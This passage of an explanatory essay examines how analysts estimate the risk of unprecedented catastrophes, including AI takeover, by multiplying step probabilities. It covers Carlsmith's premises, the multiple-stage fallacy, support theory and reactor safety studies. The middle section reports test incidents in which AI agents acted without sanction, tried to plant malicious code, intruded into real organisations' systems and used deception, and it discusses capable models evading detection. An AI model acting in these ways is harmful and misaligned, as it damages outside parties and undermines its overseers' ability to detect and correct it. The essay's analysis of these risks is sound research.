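0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounds this to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't satisfy every premise. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10% but did not restate the six probabilities, so readers can't tell which premises he now found more likely. He had described his numbers as subjective and unstable from the start. With his low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that multiplying many premises can introduce bias.

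Some of the missing frequencies matter more than others. Premise 6 is a judgement about value, so counting past events would not help, but halving its probability would only halve the total. Premise 1 has no frequency either, but people will see whether anyone builds such systems, which will settle it. Premise 5 is the serious gap. It requires a system to overcome organised opposition, adapt to it, spread its effects worldwide and prevent recovery, so its single probability of 40% covers all four kinds of unprecedented link. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 0.128, so someone who accepted them but gave premise 5 a probability of 1% would get a total of 0.13%, about a fortieth of Carlsmith's.

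### How much one unknown step can change the total

The five-step chain shows the same problem in a simpler form. With the invented rates used earlier, the first four steps have a joint probability of 0.081 if they are independent. Suppose the probability of the last step, given the other four, could be anywhere from one in a million to 0.1:

0.081 × 0.000001 = 0.000000081

0.081 × 0.1 = 0.0081

The highest total is 100,000 times the lowest, however well the analyst knows the first four steps. Using the event tree's joint probability of 0.194 instead of 0.081 would raise both totals by a factor of only 2.4. Years of research into accident rates and regulators' response times could therefore leave the overall range almost as wide.

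The joint probability of the first four steps sets an upper limit on the probability of the whole path, since the path requires all of them. If that joint probability were one in ten million, an analyst could dismiss the path without knowing anything about the fifth step. Base rates for some of the steps can therefore show that a path is unlikely, but not that it is likely. The upper limit is reliable only if the analyst has allowed for dependence among the four steps.

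An analyst who needs a single figure might average over the range for the last step. If every value between one in a million and 0.1 is equally likely, the average is about 0.05 and the total is 0.4%. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the average falls to 0.0087 and the total to 0.07%. The two answers differ by a factor of almost six, and no evidence favors either one. Even in the second calculation, nine-tenths of the average comes from values above 0.01. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether values near the top of the range are plausible, and the two sides already disagreed about that before anyone divided the catastrophe into steps.

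### How a step acquires a frequency

A step can gain a frequency once it starts to happen and someone counts the times it could have happened. This began in 2026 for one part of the chain, in which an AI agent (a system that works through a long task by itself) acts against real people or organisations without being told to.

The clearest count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July, using seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

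| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

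The 8% figure applies to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that the public models have. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. If the ten runs amounted to three independent episodes, for example, the rate would be 2.5%.

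After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. That is about 4 runs in 100,000. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher.

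AISI's rate is for attempts, most of which achieved little, while Anthropic's is for successful intrusions. AISI gave every agent internet access deliberately, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents had it only because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. If only a thousand did, the rate among those runs would be 0.6%.

Other cases have no denominator. The Hugging Face intrusion is one incident, with no count of comparable runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular, the outside company involved in Anthropic's three incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations found more attempts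 to compromise outside systems, some of them successful. One of the two was AISI, so adding up the news reports would count some incidents twice.

These counts give a first, rough frequency for the term P(tries) in the formula for leaving control, but much less information about the other terms. In AISI's ten runs and Anthropic's six, no agent tried to escape its test environment or copied itself elsewhere. With 16 runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of either is 17%, even if the runs were independent. OpenAI's models did break out of their environment, so the chance of escape is not zero.

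### Later models and larger harms

An analyst who uses these rates in an estimate that runs for decades has to make assumptions about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's three incidents involved three models. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, worked out that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. This might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, and in AISI's runs Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than the other models did.

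Even a clear fall in the rate could mean either that models make fewer attempts or that investigators detect a smaller share of them. Carlsmith calls early, containable misbehaviour a "warning shot", and argued in 2021 that more capable systems would probably produce fewer warning shots whether or not they were safer, because they would be better at predicting what people would notice. The observed rate is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. If models make an attempt in 10% of runs and investigators detect 80% of the attempts, the observed rate is 8%. If later models make an attempt in 20% of runs but investigators detect only 10% of the attempts, the observed rate falls to 2% even though the true rate has doubled.

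Detection is already incomplete. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it did not find them until July. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Investigators could estimate the detection rate by planting known cases among the records and counting how many reviewers find, although a capable system might hide its actions better than people hide the test cases.

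The incidents are also relevant to only part of Carlsmith's argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals from the claim that such systems will seek power to achieve them. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the task they had been set. The incidents therefore give little support to the first claim, but they better support the reasoning behind the second, because AISI's agents used deception without being asked to when it seemed useful for reaching their goal.

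Extrapolating to larger harms is even harder. There have been only a handful of AI incidents so far, and the losses were too small to show how quickly frequency falls with size. If incidents became common and investigators recorded the losses from each, someone could plot frequency against size, as researchers have for asteroids. There may also be obstacles to large harms that do not exist for small ones. One attentive person stopped the worst of AISI's cases, but an attack on a whole country would meet an organised response.

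### Past catastrophes as a guide to escalation

Human history may supply the missing curve. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and expressed each death toll as a share of the world's population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the population within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. Above that size, frequency fell roughly in proportion to the share killed:

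rate of events that kill at least a share r ≈ 0.0002/r per year

An event that kills at least 10% should therefore happen about once in 500 years. Dividing this rate by the rate for events that kill at least 1% gives a frequency for escalation. About one in ten catastrophes that kill at least 1% goes on to kill at least 10%. For the earlier stage, from 0.1% to 1%, Steinhardt's rates imply about one in four.

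The one-in-ten figure is conditional on an event that has already killed 1% of humanity, or more than 80 million people today. The chain reaches its last step when a system is out of control and the regulator is late, and perhaps nobody has died by then. Using one in ten as the probability of that step, which would put the whole chain at 0.0081, is therefore a mistake. To estimate the chance of going from no deaths to 1% of humanity, an analyst would need to know how many local outbreaks, border clashes and food shortages never grew into anything larger. Lists of great disasters leave those out, just as accident inquiries leave out the accidents that regulators prevented.

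The figure of one in ten is also uncertain because it relies heavily on the fitted curve. At 0.002 a year, only about one event since 1500 should have killed 10% of the population. Steinhardt thinks that older catastrophes are probably under-recorded, and he notes that the Taiping rebellion appears twice in his data, once as a war and once as a famine. Extending the curve to r = 1 would imply that one in a hundred of these catastrophes kills everyone, but no physical law justifies extending it that far. Steinhardt observes that diseases seldom wipe out a host species, because a pathogen that kills too many hosts has none left to infect. The curve might therefore fall much faster near r = 1 for epidemics, but there is no reason to think that the same limit applies to AI.

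The historical frequency also depends on the choice of reference class. Steinhardt looked at technological disasters too and found that their death tolls were all much smaller than those of his five categories. If AI belongs with industrial accidents, the historical frequency of escalation to 1% is zero. He argues that AI has more in common with epidemics and wars. Events reach a global scale either because they start large, as a change in climate does, or because something spreads by copying itself or coordinating many actors. AI systems could both copy themselves and coordinate many actors. That is a good reason not to rely on industrial accidents alone, but it doesn't show that AI systems would spread as often as diseases or armies have.

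Steinhardt uses historical data to put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity at 5% over 25 years. He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, but that figure is his own forecast.

History is even weaker evidence about recovery. Humanity survived all 17 of the events on Steinhardt's full list that killed at least 1% of people within a decade. The rule for records without failures puts the chance of not surviving such an event below about 16%, but this record could not have included a failure, because no one would have survived to compile it. Death tolls also leave out catastrophes in which people lose control without dying. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, such as by selling services that people value.

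### Whether something new must have a new part

One argument against dividing an unprecedented event into steps is that at least one step must also be unprecedented. The division would then only move the missing frequency from the whole event to that step, and could never help.

An event that has never happened can still have a probability we can calculate. The order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has almost certainly never occurred before, though no single draw in it is unusual. Its probability is 1 divided by 52 × 51 × 50 and so on down to 1. Engineers likewise use the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of a reactor accident that has never happened.

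The calculation works because the parts behave in combination as they did apart. More exactly, for each step A_k in a chain, the analyst assumes that

P(A_k | A_1 ∧ … ∧ A_(k−1)) = the frequency of A_k in past cases

The past cases need not include all the earlier steps, as long as they match the new situation in everything that affects A_k. For example, the cards already drawn from a well-shuffled pack reveal which cards remain but nothing about their order. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the extrapolation for asteroids because the system is purely physical.

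The condition can easily fail even without an opponent, as it did in the Browns Ferry fire and in Knight and Leveson's programs. In the AI chain, an adaptive system could change the probability of every step it is involved in. A human reviewer's record of catching bad code comes from code that people wrote, and a regulator's response times come from emergencies that did not react to the regulator. A very capable system can therefore make familiar steps unprecedented too, even though each still has a published rate.

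The general rule is more accurate when the new feature is part of the event's definition. Ordinary steps may lead up to an AI catastrophe, but by definition at least one step must make the loss of human control lasting or cause mass death through AI, however the steps are arranged. The order of a shuffled pack of cards has no such feature, because it consists only of ordinary draws.

Researchers can test the condition for some pairs of steps. In a closed trial, they could ask experienced maintainers to review harmless stand-ins for malicious code, some submitted by people and some by a capable agent that argues for approval. If the maintainers reject both kinds equally often, researchers can use the older rate for human attackers in the chain, at least for agents of that ability. If the maintainers reject the agent's code less often, researchers can use the agent's rate from the trial as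 the conditional probability instead.

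## How the choice of steps changes the estimate

Even if every step of a chain had a known frequency, the analyst would still have to decide where to divide a path into steps and which paths to include. In principle, the division doesn't affect the estimate, because the chain rule gives the same joint probability for two steps or twenty, as long as every conditional probability is correct. In practice it does, because people have to judge many of the probabilities, and their judgements depend on how the question is divided. Leaving out a path also changes the estimate, and the fourth premise of the argument requires a list of every path to catastrophe.

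### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver wrote "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that Silver divided the campaign into six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

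Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that the original estimate was wrong. The figures for the later stages are easier to fault. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied a chance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing several stages that must all happen, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He objects that this method can make almost any proposition look unlikely, including true ones. Several different mistakes can make the result small.

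One mistake is conditioning too weakly on the earlier stages. Each probability should assume that Trump has passed every earlier stage, and a Trump who has done so is a stronger candidate than he seemed in August 2015. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 he had also lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favour him. If the six conditional probabilities had been 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, their product would have been 14%, about nine times Silver's figure. Arbital suggests that even people who know they need conditional probabilities adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen.

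Another mistake is to treat an optional stage as required. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the sixth stage would never arise, and a 50% chance that Trump would survive it if it did. The correct factor for that stage would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Rushed testing is also an optional step in the AI chain, because a defect can survive full testing too.

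People also avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read that forecasters tend to be overconfident. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% cannot get more than 11% from ten steps, whatever the evidence. A sceptic who wants a low total therefore has a reason to list more steps. According to Arbital, the market price in March 2016 implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Both figures would have sounded rash without a market price to support them.

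The same reluctance raises the estimate if each step is something humanity must survive. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each. This implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century, even though 99% sounds optimistic for any one year.

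### The defence of multiplication

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the result is wrong, either one of the inputs is wrong or the outcome can also happen by a path that the product doesn't cover.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky used one of his posts as an example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he thought simulating his brain was unlikely to cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had left out alternative paths because he saw only one realistic route to revival. He also denied having been a motivated sceptic, since he had decided beforehand what probability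 would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman's evidence that the method works in general comes from conversion funnels, which companies use to estimate how many people will become customers. A company estimates the share of people who will pass each step, such as opening an account, and multiplies the shares. Kaufman says the results are much better than a direct guess at the overall rate. But a company can soon check its estimates against what customers do. Nobody can check estimates for the last steps of an AI catastrophe this way, so the success of funnels is only weak evidence for using the method there.

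Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning altogether, arguing that even Silver could not make it work. Kaufman points out that Yudkowsky gave only two examples, one of them the disputed cryonics post, and that it would take many more to find out whether the method usually helps or hurts. That seems right. The three mistakes are good reasons to check an estimate built from steps, but rejecting all such estimates would take more evidence than one bad election forecast.

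### Carlsmith's premises and his critics

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, made the same criticism of Carlsmith's 5% estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that when people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the combined probability drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had presented six-premise and three-premise versions of his argument, and his 5% falls between these figures. Soares worried that the probabilities mostly reflected the format of the argument.

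Carlsmith's two versions provide a rough test of whether the number of steps determines the estimate. If it did, the version with three premises should have given a much higher total, but he got about 5% from both. The test isn't decisive, because he may have chosen the second set of numbers to agree with the first.

Soares also tried both versions. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy. But the extra premises lowered his estimate by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differ by 64 points on the same six premises. Most of their disagreement is therefore about AI rather than the number of premises. For example, Soares thinks that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone,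 and that society would waste any warning it got.

Soares's remedy is to divide survival into steps as well and compare the two results. He imagines someone who thinks survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. If that person gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Soares uses these figures, which are not his own estimates, to show that moderate probabilities make either outcome look unlikely when that outcome is divided into required steps.

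Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If humanity had a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 77.5% to 46.5%. Carlsmith also argued that some claims do have many separate requirements, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. A good division captures the requirements a claim actually has and includes any connection between them as a premise. He accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in the disempowerment of humanity than he had allowed.

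The probabilities that other reviewers gave to Carlsmith's premises offer a little evidence about such connections. One analyst found a positive correlation in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises, so reviewers who rated one premise in such a pair as likely tended to rate the other as likely too. If the signs were independent coin tosses, 13 or more positives would occur only 0.4% of the time, but the analyst acknowledged that they are not independent. The analyst had also left out one anonymous reviewer, spread some of Soares's answers over several premises, and wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way. The analyst advised readers to place almost no trust in the result.

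Even a reliable correlation would describe the reviewers rather than the events, but it would still matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewers to believe. Suppose a pessimist gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9, an optimist gives each 0.3, and the reader considers them equally credible. The reader's probability for the whole chain should be 27%, the average of the pessimist's 53% and the optimist's 0.07%. Averaging the two at each step and then multiplying would give only 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If the first step happens, the pessimist becomes three times as credible as the optimist, and the reader should raise the probability of the second step from 60% to 75%. This is the same calculation as for the three safeguards that shared a bad state, except that the common cause is now one view being right.

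The LessWrong post *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* describes an estimate that may count the same evidence twice. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog divided an AI catastrophe into five stages and estimated its probability at 2.6%. He gave a 70% chance that roughly the current training methods would make AI systems safe by default. If they did not, he thought further work would probably solve the problem. The two stages together left a 9% chance of failure, which implies that he also gave the further work a 70% chance of success. The post objects that some of his reasons for optimism about the further work are merits of the same training methods, which by then would have failed. If that failure cut the further work's chance of success from 70% to 30%, his total would rise to about 6%.

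His five stages also exclude catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse an AI system that obeys them. He gave misuse a probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6% he gave the path he had divided into stages. The 2.6% is therefore the smaller part of his estimate of the risk from AI.

### How detail can raise an estimate

Dividing an event can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In one of their experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly selected death in the United States was due to various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When students judged the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

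In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can think of for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Naming the parts of H usually brings more evidence to mind, which raises s(H). If H has a support of 1 and A has 4, the judged probability is 20%. If a more detailed description raises the support for H to 1.5, the probability becomes 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about the world.

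People can overestimate the probability of specific events even when they have no reason to take a detailed description as a hint that the event is likely. Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equaled the last digit of that person's own telephone number, and the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

A report that describes many ways for an AI system to escape will tend to raise its readers' estimates of catastrophe, while one that describes many ways for people to stop it will tend to lower them. Tversky and Koehler found this effect of detail to be stronger in judgements of probability than in judgements of frequency. This modestly favours base rates, because an analyst can ask how many laboratories in a thousand have an accident each year instead of how likely one laboratory is to have an accident.

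Adding the probabilities of overlapping paths causes the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman gives the example of a person who puts the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. These figures are consistent only if any war would be against both. Kaufman made a related mistake in the first version of his cryonics estimate, which had so many miscellaneous categories that the chance of failure for "other reasons" came to 75%.

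If an event can happen by several paths, its probability must lie within these limits:

max p ≤ P(at least one path) ≤ min(1, Σp)

The probability that at least one path to catastrophe occurs equals the sum of the paths' probabilities only if no two paths can both occur. Ten paths with a probability of 10% each could therefore give anything from 10%, if they always occur together, to 100%, and would give about 65% if they were independent. Paths that are listed separately may overlap. For example, ten stories about how an AI system might escape could all be versions of one story, in which the developer has weak security.

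Avoiding extreme probabilities makes this error worse. Suppose each of ten separate paths has a true probability of 0.1%, but an analyst who is unwilling to go below 1% assigns 1% to each. The total is then 10% instead of 1%. People seldom add up their paths, though. They more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which leaves a strong impression but gives no numbers that others could check for overlap.

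### Missing branches

People are also bad at noticing what a list of paths leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this by asking people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start belonged to each branch of a fault tree. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems", to which people assigned 7.8% of failures.

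Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it 14%. They had assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches still shown.

The study also supports part of what Tversky and Koehler later proposed. According to the abstract of *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches, but adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects. The number of branches may therefore matter more than the amount of detail in each.

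An analyst of AI risk can add a branch for "other causes", as Carlsmith in effect did when he allowed a percentage point or two for similar scenarios outside his premises. The experiment suggests that people will make such a branch too small. A car manufacturer could correct this mistake by counting repair records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, so an analyst has to find missing branches by other means, such as asking people with different expertise to draw their own trees before seeing anyone else's.

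### Allowing for a flawed analysis

A missing branch is one of several ways in which a whole analysis can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is always conditional on the calculation being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the analysis is flawed. A published estimate supplies only P(X|A).

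Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report contains a serious error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which implied that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, because many never lead to a retraction. They divide the possible flaws into an inadequate theory, a poor model and a mistaken calculation. On mistaken calculations,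 they note that even hospitals, which have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was the main test case because some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the collider's safety assessment was in error. The assessment alone therefore could not justify putting the chance of destruction as low as one in a billion. The actual chance could still be lower than 1 in 100, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

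The formula matters a great deal when an AI estimate comes from multiplying small probabilities. Four independent steps of 1% each give a probability of one in a hundred million. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analyst has overlooked a dependence or a path, and that the probability of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 5,000 times the calculated figure. More precise base rates for the four steps would not noticeably change this result.

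For larger estimates, allowing for a possible flaw in the analysis can raise or lower the probability. Suppose an analysis gives 5% and has a 20% chance of being flawed. The 80% chance that it is sound contributes 4% to the total. If the risk given a flaw is 1%, the total is 4.2%, and if it is 30%, the total is 10%. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty does not always raise a risk. Their argument for a higher figure applies when the calculated probability is so low that almost any alternative would be higher.

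The formula also needs P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe when the best available analysis has failed. Ord and colleagues say this is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. It can't come from the analysis that failed, and for AI it has no base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective figures applies fully to it.

A second analysis can reduce the problem if its errors are independent of the first's. Two arguments that each have a 1% chance of a flaw would then both be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. But Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without consulting one another, and analysts of AI risk often read one another's work. Ten reviews that use Carlsmith's six premises would all miss any path to catastrophe that he left out.

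### When dividing a question helps

The best experimental support for decomposition comes from estimates of quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found that people estimated unfamiliar quantities more accurately when they worked through simpler questions first, especially if they knew little about the answer. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, found that people did better with a complete set of steps than with less help or none.

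MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, then tested when decomposition helps. They gave ten problems to 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For more ordinary quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

This makes sense for a quantity such as the number of cigarettes smoked in a country each year. Few people have a sense of the total, but many have some idea of the population, the share who smoke and how many cigarettes a smoker smokes a day. Errors in these guesses can partly cancel, because someone may guess one figure too high and another too low.

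The probability of an AI catastrophe is also very uncertain, and on some views extreme, so the experiments give some reason to divide it into steps. The comparison is imperfect because the participants' steps multiplied to exactly the right quantity, with no missing paths, and experimenters could look up the answer. Errors in probabilities are also less likely to cancel. If the correct probability of a step is 0.95, someone can underestimate it by a factor of ten but can't overestimate it by more than about 5%.

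### Distributions in place of single figures

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six steps based on Carlsmith's premises, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe from an AGI that nobody controls. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while the product of the average probabilities for the six steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

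Dividing the question therefore gave an estimate about a fifth lower for the whole group and a quarter lower for the experts. Soares predicted a lower result, but this is far from the 1 in 64 that his rule suggests for six steps. The survey does not show which method is more accurate. People also answered both kinds of question together, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

The essay's main argument is that multiplying averages hides how much people disagree. Its method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why nobody has detected alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times to produce a distribution of possible risks instead of a single figure. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

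Many results are low because one low answer makes the product small, and no other answer can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and the total stays at 1.3% even if the sixth step is certain.

The headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, which is the 5,000th root of their product. The probability of catastrophe that the distribution implies is instead the ordinary average, which is higher because a geometric mean gives great weight to very small values. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 0.1% of the time. The chance of heads is the ordinary average, 45%, but the geometric mean is 3%.

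The simulation's results show that 1.6% is too low for the overall probability. The 5% of cases with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The ordinary average should be close to the 18.7% from the original multiplication, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent. The essay acknowledges that its ordinary average is much higher than 1.6% and that people could dispute which figure gives fair betting odds. It emphasizes the finding that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and recommends research into whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world.

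That finding is harder to dismiss, but it relies on treating disagreement among 42 people as a set of possible worlds. Independent draws can also combine one person's optimism about a step with another's pessimism about the next, producing a combination that nobody believes. The essay itself calls its method "incredibly brittle" if the answers are correlated. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, keeping each person's answers together would raise the ordinary average, which may partly explain why the direct estimates were higher. It would not change the geometric mean, which depends only on the product of all the answers and not on how they are grouped. The 1.6% figure therefore cannot reflect the dependence between steps, which is the main concern of the multiple-stage fallacy.

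The treatment of extreme answers also affects the headline figure. The essay changed any answer of 0% to 1% and any of 100% to 99% so that it could convert the probabilities to odds. If anyone answered 0%, changing that to 0.1% would have produced a lower figure.

The essay also includes a version with four steps instead of six, which gave nearly the same geometric mean, although fewer of the simulated risks were very low. This is some evidence that the estimate doesn't depend much on how this particular path is divided, but the test did not add any new paths. The essay notes that its model allows for only one AGI. If containing one system does nothing to contain the next, the number of systems matters too. Ten systems with an independent risk of 1.6% each would give a 15% chance of at least one catastrophe.

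## How estimates of this kind fared for reactors, nuclear terrorism and laboratory-made pandemics

Nobody can look up the probability of an unprecedented event, but what happens in later years may provide some evidence about it. Before any reactor of the type they studied had suffered a meltdown, engineers estimated how often reactor cores would melt, and several have melted since. Other researchers made similar estimates for a nuclear attack by terrorists and for a pandemic caused by disputed experiments on influenza. Those estimates are much harder to judge, because no terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb and nobody has traced a pandemic to those experiments.

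### Reactor estimates before 1975

The first attempts to estimate the risk of a reactor disaster from its parts failed. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events". Analysts would study each event separately and then combine the results. Eight months later, General Electric concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, their data did not suit the calculation, and the statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

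In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a contractor calculate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor multiplied small probabilities together and got answers ranging from one in a hundred million a year to one in ten million billion a year. The lowest figure was not credible, because it implied that a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Commission staff understood that the contractor had not been able to properly estimate the chance of several failures sharing a common cause, and the agency did not publish the work.

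### How the Reactor Safety Study reached 1 in 20,000

The agency started again in 1972, partly because a senator had asked to see the unpublished work. It chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a team of about 60 people for three years. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the data might be too poor for accurate results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

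Commercial reactors of the type in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. When a record contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the length of the record, which here is 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 reactors would average 1.5 meltdowns a year, so the record alone was not enough to establish that the reactors were safe.

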